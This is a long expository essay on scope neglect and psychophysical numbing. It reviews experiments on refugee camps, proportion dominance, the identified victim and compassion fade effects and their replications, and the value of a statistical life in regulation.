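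*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports an early demonstration. In the summer of 1994, more than a million people had fled ethnic warfare in Rwanda, and many were dying of cholera in camps in neighbouring Zaire. The researchers asked 54 undergraduates to imagine they were officials in a small developing country, deciding what to fund. One programme would repair the country's roads and another would create jobs. Two more would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. All four programmes cost about the same.

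The students compared the programmes in pairs, none of which included both camps. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant they preferred helping the refugees to the roads or jobs, the average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. The difference is modest, but too large to put down to chance. Nearly all the students then confirmed that the two water programmes would save the same number of people. Even so, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the large camp.

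There could be good reasons to prefer the small camp. A little water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot, or the people saved there might catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and several of them saw it as a reason to help the large camp.

The bird survey varied the number saved, and the answers should have risen with it. In this experiment the number saved is always 4,500, so anyone who values all lives equally should give the same answer for both camps. The experiment measures how strongly proportions influence people, and is only indirect evidence of how they respond to the number saved. For example, a student might value each life in the small camp 10 per cent more than a life in the large one, yet still value saving 2,000 people in either camp exactly twice as much as saving 1,000.

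### An analogy with weights and lamps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain their result by analogy with Weber's law, which the physiologist Ernst Weber proposed in the 1830s. People notice a change in weight or brightness only if it is at least a certain percentage of the original amount. If that percentage is 2, someone holding one kilogram will notice an extra 20 grams, but someone holding ten kilograms will need an extra 200. In the camps, the number of people at risk corresponds to the original weight, and the 4,500 saved correspond to the change, which is 41 per cent of the small camp but only 1.8 per cent of the large one.

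Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues named this flattening of the response curve psychophysical numbing. They cite an experiment by Summers, Slovic and two others in which people judged the death tolls of wars. The judgements followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as great, not three times as they write. When people saw deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, making the judgements almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths. Judgements of death tolls, like judgements of budgets, can depend heavily on the unit.

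The analogy with Weber's law is limited because the law is about changes that people fail to detect, and the students knew from the questionnaire that each programme would save 4,500 people. To explain why they valued the same number differently, the researchers turn to prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In that theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before, so cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 feels like a greater achievement than cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000.

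### One plane, eight scenarios

A larger experiment can be used to check this explanation. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 162 University of Oregon students about a plane with a water-purification system that could keep 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The students rated the benefit of sending it to a camp, from 0 to 8, in eight scenarios. The scenarios varied whether the camp had 11,000 or 250,000 people, whether it was already getting a little or a lot of clean water, and whether the system was certain to work or had a 60 per cent chance of working.

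The average rating was 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. Students would have sent the plane to the small camps 93 per cent of the time and to the large ones 59 per cent of the time. These figures exclude the 17 per cent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

If students had followed a curve like the one in prospect theory, the amount of water a camp already had should have mattered a great deal. The percentages in the scenarios imply about 3,300 disease victims in a small camp and 75,000 in a large one. The table shows how many still lacked water before and after the plane arrived, with a square root as an example of a flattening curve.

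| Camp | Share of water need met | Victims without water | Benefit on a square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little prior aid | 5% to 50% | 3,167 to 1,667 | 15.4 |
| Small, much prior aid | 50% to 95% | 1,667 to 167 | 27.9 |
| Large, little prior aid | 5% to 7% | 71,250 to 69,750 | 2.8 |
| Large, much prior aid | 93% to 95% | 5,250 to 3,750 | 11.2 |

On this curve, the plane does four times as much good in a large camp that already has most of its water as in one that has hardly any. The students' ratings differed much less. Across both camp sizes, the average rating was 5.73 with much prior aid and 5.27 with little, a gap of 0.46 points, compared with 1.92 points between small and large camps. Prior aid also didn't matter more in the large camps, although the curve suggests it should. Ratings from 0 to 8 can't be matched exactly to a curve, but the students seem to have followed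 a simpler rule and rated the plane higher when it would meet a larger share of the camp's need. Every page gave them that share, which was 45 per cent in the small camps and 2 per cent in the large ones.

Students marked down the large camps just as much when 93 per cent of the need for clean water was already met as when the camps had almost none. This also counts against worries about riots and infection as the explanation, since those worries should have been greatest in a large camp when water was scarcest.

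The plane's reliability provides a small test of sensitivity to scope. A plane that is certain to work saves 1,500 people, while one with a 60 per cent chance of working saves 900 on average. The extra 600 expected lives raised the rating by only 0.34 points. The size of the camp affected the rating more than five times as much, though it made no difference to the number saved.

### How many lives justify $10 million

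Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity. Three institutions each wanted $10 million to fund a new treatment for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the previous year. For each disease, the students wrote down the smallest number of lives the treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

About 65 per cent asked for more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives, from the least deadly disease to the deadliest. At those medians, a treatment for the least deadly disease had to save one life for every $1,100 or so, and a treatment for the deadliest had to save one for every $100. The elasticity of the required number of lives with respect to the death toll would be 1 if students wanted every treatment to save the same share of victims,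 and 0 if they wanted every treatment to save the same number. Between the least deadly disease and the deadliest, the median answers give an elasticity of 0.81, which is close to requiring a fixed share.

Another 28 per cent of students gave the same number for all three diseases. Their median was only 100 lives ($100,000 per life), far fewer than the other students required even for the disease with the fewest deaths. The other students probably used the death tolls as a starting point. A student who sees that a disease kills 290,000 people and thinks a decent treatment should save a third of them will write down a very large number without asking what a life is worth.

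The students then learned what the treatments would achieve and ranked them. The first would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, the second 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. This time 60 per cent ranked them by the number saved and only 16 per cent by the share saved. Seeing the three numbers together made it obvious which was largest, as research on joint evaluation would predict. But a quarter still ranked the first treatment highest, though it would save 10,000 fewer people than the third.

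### The small camp loses

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the roads-and-jobs experiment three times and the water-plane experiment twice in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021). They recruited a total of 4,799 people from the United States and Britain through the websites Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of variation in the answers that camp size explains, leaving out variation explained by other factors.

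| Experiment | Original result | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Camps against roads and jobs | 0.14 for the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 for the large camp |
| Water plane | 0.55 for the small camp | 0.62 and 0.24 for the small camp |

The plane result held up both times, though one of the effects was less than half the original size. The result with the roads and jobs went the other way in all three attempts, with people preferring the programme in the large camp, a pattern Ziano and colleagues call psychophysical sensitization. These three replications deserve more weight than the original study of 54 students, because they all failed in the same direction and had far more participants.

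Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including whether people judge options alone or together, how the comparison works, political ideology, knowledge of the subject, and a tendency to put one's own country first. The last fits the design well. In the experiment whose result reversed, aid to refugees competes with roads and jobs in the official's own country. A camp of 250,000 may make the emergency abroad look serious enough to come before unemployment at home, while a camp of 11,000 may not. The plane experiment has no competing domestic option, and it states the percentages. Students in 1994 had also been seeing the Rwandan camps on the news, so they may have already known that the crisis was huge.

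Whatever the cause, Weber's law can't explain both results, because an effect of perception should not reverse when the alternative is a road. The size of the camp influenced people in both experiments, but whether a larger camp made the same number of lives seem more or less worth saving depended on the question they were asked.

### Giving up lives for a better percentage

Both programmes save the same number of lives, so preferring the small camp does no harm. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, separates such harmless preferences from those that leave more people dead. In one of his problems, one fire engine can save all 10 people in a small house or 10 of the 100 in a big one. Across three such problems, about people, pandas and horses, psychology students chose the option that saved the larger share 62 per cent of the time. When the other option would save 11 instead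 of 10, other students still chose the larger share 35 per cent of the time.

The food-aid study in Vienna by Dickert and colleagues asked participants to choose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247, so helping the larger share meant feeding three fewer people. The test statistics imply that 24 of the 36 people who answered chose to feed the 102. A few minutes earlier, only ten of the 41 participants had rejected the plan that gave aid in proportion to need, so at least 14 of those 24 must have endorsed it.

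| Choice | Larger share | Larger number | Lives or other units given up for the larger share | Chose the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickert and colleagues | 102 of 115 | 105 of 247 | 3% | 67% |
| Mata, students | 10 of 10 | 11 of 100 | 9% | 35% |
| Mata, online participants | five problems, such as 120 of 150 otters | such as 124 of 800 otters | 2% to 9% | 52% |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, ranking task | 10,000 of 15,000 | 20,000 of 290,000 | 50% | 25% |

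The samples and questions differ too much for exact comparison, but the larger share was most popular where choosing it made little difference to the number of lives saved. The Vienna question is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears, because it didn't say that the two projects cost the same, although Dickert and colleagues assume they did. People could also have treated a difference of three lives as a tie, but in the ranking task, choosing the larger share meant saving 10,000 fewer lives.

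In both of Mata's experiments, people who gave up lives or animals for a larger share tended to answer faster. In the online one, they also did somewhat worse on tests of arithmetic and of the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Mata concludes that the larger share is the answer that comes to mind first and that people need to think to reject it. Daniel Bartels's earlier work supports this, since he found that people who had been swayed by proportions agreed afterwards that they should not have been. However, of Mata's five online problems in which choosing the larger share meant saving fewer, only one involved human lives. The others involved birds, jobs, otters and fish, and people may reason about a bird population in ways they would not apply to people in a burning house.

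### When the number stands alone

People may rely on the proportion saved partly because the number saved means little to them on its own. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a study of how donors feel about children they cannot help, treats the proportion as a cue to whether help is effective. *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations* gives a similar explanation, that helping 10 people out of 11 seems more useful than helping 10 out of 1,000.

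*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) is a better source of evidence about the number itself. It is often cited for varying the number of lives saved tenfold and finding no effect on people's valuations, which would be an elasticity of 0. Baron and Greene tested several explanations for such flat answers in 11 experiments. The results generally went against the explanations that people think they are making a contribution, enjoy the warm glow of taking part, or run into a budget limit.

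*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes how Baron and Greene tested the first idea. A donation buys a little more of a good however large the programme is, so people who think they are donating have little reason to consider its size. Baron and Greene told participants that the programme's size was fixed, and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their fair share of its cost. This should have made the size matter, but participants were no more sensitive to it.

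Baron and Greene conclude that people respond to the type of good and pay much less attention to the quantity. Saving lives is important, so people place a high value on a programme that saves lives, whether it saves 20 or 200. Baron reports that people became more sensitive to quantity when they compared two expenditures, much as the students in Oregon did when they saw three treatments side by side.

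### One American life and four Chinese lives

If a death matters more when it takes a larger share of a population, a death in a small country matters more than one in a large country. In *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, Mata and Vaz (2026) tested whether people accept this by asking 200 people about a disaster that kills ten people in each of two villages, one four or eight times larger than the other. About 70 per cent thought the deaths were worse in the small village. How much larger the other village was hardly affected the answers. On a nine-point scale with a midpoint of 5, the average was 6.18 when it was four times larger and 6.38 when it was eight times larger.

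This average combines answers to three questions, one of which asked where the villagers would suffer more. Someone could reasonably expect more suffering in the small village and still think all twenty lives were worth the same.

The next experiment used real countries. Some American students read, for example, that China has four times as many people as the United States, and said how many Chinese deaths would be as tragic as one American death. About 54 per cent gave a number above one. Other students compared the United States with a smaller country, Egypt or Ethiopia, and said how many American deaths would be as tragic as one death there. Only about 30 per cent gave a number above one. Among students who compared two foreign countries, about 42 per cent did.

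Mata and Vaz call this motivated reasoning, meaning that people think in proportions when it suits their own side. But some students who put one American above several Chinese may have cared more about Americans, and would have made the same choice if the populations had been equal. The strongest evidence of proportional thinking is the 30 per cent who applied it against their own country. Even that figure may overstate how common such thinking is, because the question opened with the ratio of the two populations, which could have prompted people to use it.

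A third experiment, with 183 people and two imaginary countries at war, has the same problem. People valued lives in the smaller country more highly when the larger one had attacked it than when both were victims, which could reflect anger at the aggressor rather than a belief about proportions. Another result is harder to explain by anger. The same people were more willing to accept that 1,000 deaths in the small country equal 4,000 in the large one than that one death equals four. The ratio is the same, so anyone who believed in it should have accepted both.

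Few people would accept everything the rule implies. The United States has several hundred times as many people as Iceland, so saving one Icelander would count as much as saving several hundred Americans.

### When the share does matter

Saving a high proportion of people can be a sign that a treatment works. Deaths from a disease rise and fall from year to year, so if a treatment seems to save 100 people out of 290,000, the improvement may be luck. A drop from 15,000 deaths to 5,000 is much less likely to be luck. A high success rate also suggests that the treatment could save more people if it reached more patients. The students who required treatments for deadlier diseases to save more lives may have reasoned this way. But this reasoning applies only when the results are in doubt, so it gives no reason to prefer the small camp when everyone agrees that 4,500 people will live in either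 case, or to save 102 lives rather than 105.

The share may also matter because a group's survival is at stake. If ten people die in a village of thirty, the survivors may be unable to bring in the harvest or keep the school open, and some families may lose several members. Ten deaths in a city do not have these effects. Dickert and colleagues accept that saving the largest possible proportion makes sense when a whole group might otherwise disappear, and they suggest that some people may have seen the smaller camp this way. But this seems a poor description of the camps, because the refugees in both were Rwandans whom the war had driven from their homes, and nothing in the questionnaire suggested that either camp was a separate people with its own language or way of life.

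Finishing a job can also have special value. Curing the last few patients in an outbreak protects everyone they would have infected, so curing the last 2 per cent can be worth more than curing the first 2 per cent. This doesn't apply to the water-plane scenarios, which all left at least 5 per cent of the need unmet.

In each of these cases the share matters because it affects something else, such as future patients or the survivors' way of life. Without such a reason, the result depends on where someone draws the group's boundary. An aid agency could divide the camp of 250,000 on paper into about 23 sections of 11,000 and send all the water to one of them. The programme would then save 41 per cent of the section instead of 1.8 per cent of the camp, but it would still save 4,500 people.

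## Giving to one sick child or to eight

People who judge a programme by the share of a group it saves have a reason to favour appeals for one person, because a donor who saves a single sick child saves the whole group. Some psychologists go further and claim that total concern falls as the number of victims rises, so that eight sick children together receive less concern than one would alone. They call this compassion fade. It is a stronger claim than scope neglect, which requires only that the eight receive about as much concern as the one, and than psychophysical numbing, in which total concern still rises with the number of victims.

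An appeal for one child usually differs from an appeal for many in two ways. The child has a name and a face, and she is the only victim shown. The identified victim effect is the tendency to give more to victims whom donors can identify. The singularity effect is the tendency to give more to one victim than to several in the same need. If one poster shows a named girl and another gives a famine statistic, the posters differ in both ways, so comparing the donations can't separate the two effects.

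In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) varied whether the recipient had already been chosen and kept the number of people in need the same. In a laboratory game, players who had kept their money could give some to a player who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if the experimenters had already drawn that number than if the draw was about to happen. People also gave more to a housing charity when its letter said that the family who would get the house "has been selected" than when it said "will be selected", though neither letter described the family.

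### Eight children in a Jerusalem hospital appeal

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of children who needed help and whether they were identified. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive new drug to survive. In every version, treatment required raising 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) soon, and the drug would go to all of the children or none. The students said how much they would give. The table shows their mean answers in shekels and adds the elasticities.

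| What students knew about the children | One child | Eight children | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that they were ill | 47.17 | 44.11 | −0.03 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 | 0.28 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 | −0.24 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 | −0.32 |

Identifying the victims raised gifts a great deal when there was one child but made no difference when there were eight. Students who saw pictures offered nearly 84 shekels for one child and about 5 shekels per child for the group. Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that giving falls as the number of victims rises, but this is the only drop from one to eight that Kogut and Ritov report as statistically significant. Each cell of the table has only about 30 students, and their answers varied so much that the other rows could easily have come out differently. Across all four rows, the number of children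 had no significant effect, which Kogut and Ritov call "quantity neglect".

In a follow-up with 112 students, people felt the most distress about the single identified child. A third experiment found the same pattern of giving with real money.

### What a warning did to gifts for Rokia

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to reduce the identified victim effect by teaching people about it. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a short survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger in Africa, such as that three million Zambians were short of food. The average gift was $2.83 from those who read about Rokia and $1.17 from those who read the statistics.

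Half the participants had first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell down a well in Texas and for whom the public sent more than $700,000. After the lesson, people gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the people in the statistics. The two amounts were similar only because these participants gave less for Rokia than those who hadn't read the lesson.

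The phrase "react more strongly" could have sounded like a hint that people give too much to children like Rokia. Small and colleagues therefore told 99 other people either that people react more strongly to individuals or that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, which rules out that explanation. But all 99 had read some version of the lesson, and perhaps any mention of research on donors makes people wary of an appeal.

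Statistics had a similar effect to the lesson. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia and $1.43 when they read her story with the same statistics. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) cites a more recent study in which encouraging people to deliberate, like the lesson, reduced gifts to one person without increasing gifts to many.

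For Small and colleagues, the bias is only that people care inconsistently. They don't say that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, since nobody knows the correct amount to give a stranger. They add that the inconsistency may be worth tolerating if stories of single children raise more money than any other appeal.

The two appeals differed in more than identity and number. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help. Hers also concerned only a child, while the statistics, presented as a list, included adults. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

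### From one child to two

Compassion might begin to fade with the second child. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested this on Swedish students in *Compassion Fade* (2014). The first two experiments used Rokia and a nine-year-old boy called Moussa. The table gives average gifts in Swedish kronor.

| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gifts, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
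| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real gifts, 107 students who saw all three sizes | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical gifts, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Hypothetical gifts, children of one family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

People gave less to the larger group every time the children were unrelated, but the difference was much smaller with real money. The drop from 24.5 to 21.5 kronor is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a decrease but not an increase. The result from the 107 students who saw all three group sizes is more surprising, because they could compare the sizes and still gave about 14 per cent less to eight children than to one.

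The last two rows come from one experiment with 131 students. Västfjäll and colleagues showed some of the students the children together in one photograph and described them as a family. This removed the decline, but eight siblings still received only as much as one child.

A fourth experiment asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for dealing with a chemical leak. Plan A had an even chance of 40 or 60 deaths, and plan B an even chance of none or 150. About half chose B, though its expected toll was higher. When B's better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34 per cent chose it, compared with 33 per cent for two named engineers and 40 per cent for three. Västfjäll and colleagues see this as reluctance to risk an identified life. However, many students had liked B because it might kill no one, and even an anonymous death would have removed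 that possibility. No version had an anonymous engineer, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Why concern might fade

One explanation is that people can attend closely to only one person, and that attention strengthens feeling. They expect an individual to have a coherent character, so they think harder about her and form a clearer impression than they would of a group. The result with the family fits this explanation, because siblings in one photograph are easier to see as a unit. Västfjäll and colleagues also found that activity in the cheek muscle people use to smile was strongest when students looked at one child and much weaker when they looked at two or eight.

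Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne offered another possible explanation. They argued that people turn their attention away from large numbers of victims to avoid being overwhelmed by distress. Västfjäll and colleagues found little sign of this. Students' negative feelings tended to rise with the number of children but didn't predict how much they gave, while their positive feelings fell and did predict it. This evidence is limited because, in the experiment with real gifts, students rated their feelings after deciding how much to give, and giving more may have made them feel better.

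Donors may also feel that their help is too small to matter. People who read about Rokia and then about three million hungry Zambians are reminded of everyone they can't help, and giving feels less worthwhile. Psychologists call this pseudoinefficacy, "pseudo" because five dollars buys Rokia the same amount of food however many other people are hungry. In the Swedish experiment with hypothetical gifts, students rated the chance that their money would make a real difference at 4.4 out of 5 for one child and 4.1 for two. But this small drop did not statistically account for the gap in gifts, while the difference in feelings did.

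Small and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of feeling from the sense that giving is futile. Before the appeal, 165 people either answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby", or did short calculations about speed and distance. Those who had described their feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and those who had done calculations gave her $1.19. Gifts in response to the statistics averaged about $1.50 in both groups. The calculations gave no information about hunger, so a sense of futility can't easily explain why people who did them gave Rokia less.

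### From sick children to genocide

Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, used these experiments to explain why the world so often fails to stop mass murder. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered some 800,000 people in about 100 days. Two weeks into the slaughter, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270. In 2004, the nightly news programmes of the three main American networks devoted a total of 26 minutes to the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan.

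Slovic argues that reports of such numbers produce no mental image and therefore no feeling, and that without feeling people do not act. This idea underlies his falling curve, on which feeling begins to weaken at the second victim. He calls the loss of feeling psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined for rescuers in Hiroshima, who shut off their feelings so they could keep working. Slovic concludes that people cannot rely on their moral feelings in such cases and need laws and institutions that compel a response.

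This extends experiments on small gifts to a handful of children a long way, and Slovic says the account needs further testing. One of his own examples is hard to square with it. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had a vast number of victims, yet private donors gave more than $1 billion. Slovic attributes their generosity to vivid news coverage. If he is right, large numbers don't prevent compassion, and the weak response to Darfur was due to a lack of coverage.

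Stopping a genocide also requires government action, and support for policies may not follow the same pattern as donations. Hart and colleagues cite the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. A story about one person can lead people to blame that person. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policies more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than to one.

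Slovic's case for institutions still holds even if compassion does not fall as the number of victims rises. If people care no more about 800,000 deaths than about 8,000, a government that waits for public feeling to match the scale of a massacre will still act too late.

### Larger studies

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results on the identified victim effect from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, so identification explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in appeals with a single victim, especially a photographed child in poverty. The largest studies, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004, found almost no effect.

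When small studies find large effects and large ones find none, small studies that found no effect probably went unpublished. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results to correct for this, and the correlation fell to 0.002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. They also repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics and found no difference. Based on the margin of error in FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, identification explains at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in gifts. A warning can only reduce favouritism towards the identified child if people show it in the first place.

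Hart and colleagues ran an experiment in which 924 Americans each read about one poor single mother, five, or millions, with or without a picture of one of them. In a second experiment, with 1,085 people, they corrected the unequal materials they had criticised in the Rokia study. They found no significant difference between the individual and the group in either experiment.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the original claim in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They used Kogut and Ritov's photographs and story, changed the cost of the drug to $500,000, and asked Americans to imagine they had just earned $5 and could give some of it away. They analyzed data from 1,835 people, 930 of whom were in the same four conditions as the original follow-up experiment.

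| | One, identified | Eight, identified | One, unidentified | Eight, unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, 112 students | 52.96 shekels | 29.95 shekels | 36.06 shekels | 45.37 shekels |
| Majumder and colleagues, 930 people | $2.75 | $2.72 | $2.85 | $2.70 |

The other 905 people learned that the children were American or Russian. They offered less to the Russians, and least to a group of eight Russians ($2.22). Across all 1,835 people, groups received 17 cents less than single children, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Donations may therefore fall very slightly for groups, but by much less than the drop of more than 40 per cent among identified children in the original study.

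Some of the contrary evidence comes from researchers who helped establish the effects. Västfjäll co-wrote both *Compassion Fade* and the 2024 paper by Moche and colleagues, which reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Pictures and stories of a child often made people feel more, but did not make them give more. In an appeal for a hospital that treats childhood cancer, people offered $56 after reading a letter from parents to their dead child and $71 after reading a plain description of the hospital's work. Moche and colleagues note that the effect may still exist in some settings, since their participants were taking surveys for pay and gave only hypothetical money. Other recent findings also differ on whether people respond more to one person or to several. Majumder and colleagues list one study in which three adults received more help than one, and another in which people felt more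 compassion for eight children than for one.

### Whether equal gifts are a mistake

Almost equal gifts to one child and to eight are strong evidence against compassion fade. They are also a clear case of scope neglect, because an eightfold increase in lives changed the average by three cents. A headline that the effect "failed to replicate" can mislead here. The replication removed the claim that people give less to more victims, but it did not find that they give more. Moche and colleagues came to a similar conclusion when they asked people to buy Christmas presents for 20 or 200 poor children. They found no robust sign of a decline, but also no significant increase. (The averages were $39 and $75, an elasticity of 0.28, but the answers varied too much to rule out chance.)

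The $5 limit makes the flat result less informative. Proportional giving would have required $22 for the eight, and even if everyone had given the full $5, the elasticity would have been only 0.29. The limit could also have hidden a decline, because someone willing to give $20 to one child and $5 to eight would have answered $5 both times. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, since Small and colleagues had found large differences within the same limit. The use of imaginary money isn't an obvious explanation either, since it did not make people less sensitive to scope in Chung's rainforest experiment.

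Donors also have a good reason to give the same amount to one child as to eight. The experiment asked people for a contribution, not for the value of the children's lives. Both appeals needed $500,000, so a donor who wants to give her fair share should give the same amount to either.

But a contribution to the eight does more good. Suppose someone would give $5 for one child only if the gift raised the chance of reaching the target by at least 1 in 50,000. If she values the children equally, an increase of 1 in 400,000 should be enough for eight. Some people who would give nothing for one child should therefore give something for the group, and the average contribution should rise a little unless these extra donors believe the group will reach its target without them. This argument does not imply that the average should rise eightfold.

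Kogut and Ritov also asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven. Slovic reports that 69 per cent chose the seven. Someone who would give $5 to either appeal can consistently choose the seven, because she is deciding where the money goes, not how much to give. The same choice is much harder to explain if she would give more to the child alone.

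## Regulations that save 10, 100 or 1,000 lives

A donor can give $5 to one sick child or to eight without deciding what a life is worth. But a government agency considering a rule on car safety or clean water has to judge whether the lives it would save are worth the money it would cost manufacturers and customers. U.S. agencies usually choose a dollar value for one life and multiply it by the number of deaths the rule should prevent.

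### From $100 to $10 million

The dollar value comes from what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them will die, and together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 100,000 people it belongs to. Dividing one person's offer by the cut in risk gives the same answer:

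$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

The figure only makes sense for risks that are small for each person. It is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

At $10 million per life, a rule that prevents 10 deaths a year is worth $100 million a year, one that prevents 100 is worth $1 billion, and one that prevents 1,000 is worth $10 billion. If each rule cost $500 million a year, the agency would reject the first and adopt the other two. Its valuations have a scope elasticity of exactly 1 because it values every life equally.

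Economists estimate the value per life in two ways. One is to work out how much extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. Johnson and Finkel point out in *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits* that this assumes workers know the risks and have the power to bargain over them. The other is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a safer product or treatment. Surveys avoid those assumptions, but they depend on people responding sensibly to very small probabilities.

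### Why offers should rise with the cut in risk

In the dispute over environmental surveys, economists could defend weak responses to scope by saying that people care less about each further lake or bird. That defence hardly works for small risks to one's own life. Let p be a person's risk of dying, r the cut in that risk, and x the most the person would pay for it. Write U(y) for how well off the person is when alive with income y, and count death as 0. At the highest acceptable price, the person is equally well off with and without the deal:

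(1 − p + r) × U(y − x) = (1 − p) × U(y).

If x is small compared with income, U(y − x) is close to U(y) − x × U′(y), where U′(y) is the benefit of one more dollar. Substituting this, and treating p and r as tiny, gives

x ≈ r × U(y)/U′(y).

The fraction at the end is the value of a statistical life, and it does not depend on r. A person who would pay $100 for the first 1-in-100,000 cut in her risk of death should pay very nearly $100 for the next, because she is only $100 poorer and her chance of survival has hardly changed.

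The table compares a person whose offers are proportional with one whose offers have an elasticity of 0.2. The last column uses the second person's answers to value a rule that prevents 100 deaths.

| Cut in risk | Proportional offer | Value per life | Offer with elasticity 0.2 | Value per life | Value of preventing 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million | $100 | $10 million | $1 billion |
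| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | $158 | $1.6 million | $158 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million | $251 | $250,000 | $25 million |

Few households could easily find $10,000, so the offers in the last row may reasonably be less than proportional. But budget limits don't explain why people would pay only $58 more for a tenfold larger cut in risk. With answers like these, the value of a life depends mainly on which risk the researcher asked about, and so does whether a rule that costs $500 million is judged worth adopting.

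### Chlorinated water in Illinois

*Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) describes the drinking-water survey that Kahneman and colleagues used as an example of weak sensitivity. The survey took place in Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000 people whose water had exceeded the federal limit for trihalomethanes. These chemicals form during chlorination and slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 to 30 years later.

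To make the risks understandable, interviewers spent about half an hour in each home and showed people a ladder of risks with magnified sections for the smallest ones. They also compared risks to smoking. One airline flight was as dangerous as smoking two cigarettes in a lifetime, and working as a Hollywood stuntman was as dangerous as smoking 33,000. Of the 286 people they approached, 237 completed the interview. Each person said how much more their household would pay on its annual water bill for each of three cuts in risk. One randomly assigned group valued small cuts and the other valued larger ones.

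Kahneman and colleagues' figures for this survey imply an elasticity of 0.22. But they give the smallest risk as 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people, while Carson and Mitchell's paper gives it as 0.04 per 100,000. The confusion over units is understandable, because one paragraph of that paper uses "per thousand". The smallest cuts that the two groups valued were 0.04 and 2.43 per 100,000, which differ by a factor of 61 rather than 600. With the same dollar figures, the elasticity is ln(15.23/3.78)/ln(2.43/0.04), or 0.34. People in Herrin were somewhat more sensitive to the size of the cut than those in the British road survey, whose elasticity was 0.23.

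The share of respondents who would pay nothing also shows that they noticed the size of the risk. In the group that valued small cuts in risk, 87 per cent would pay nothing for the smallest cut. In the other group, 58 per cent would pay nothing for the smallest cut they valued and 20 per cent for the largest, 8.93 per 100,000.

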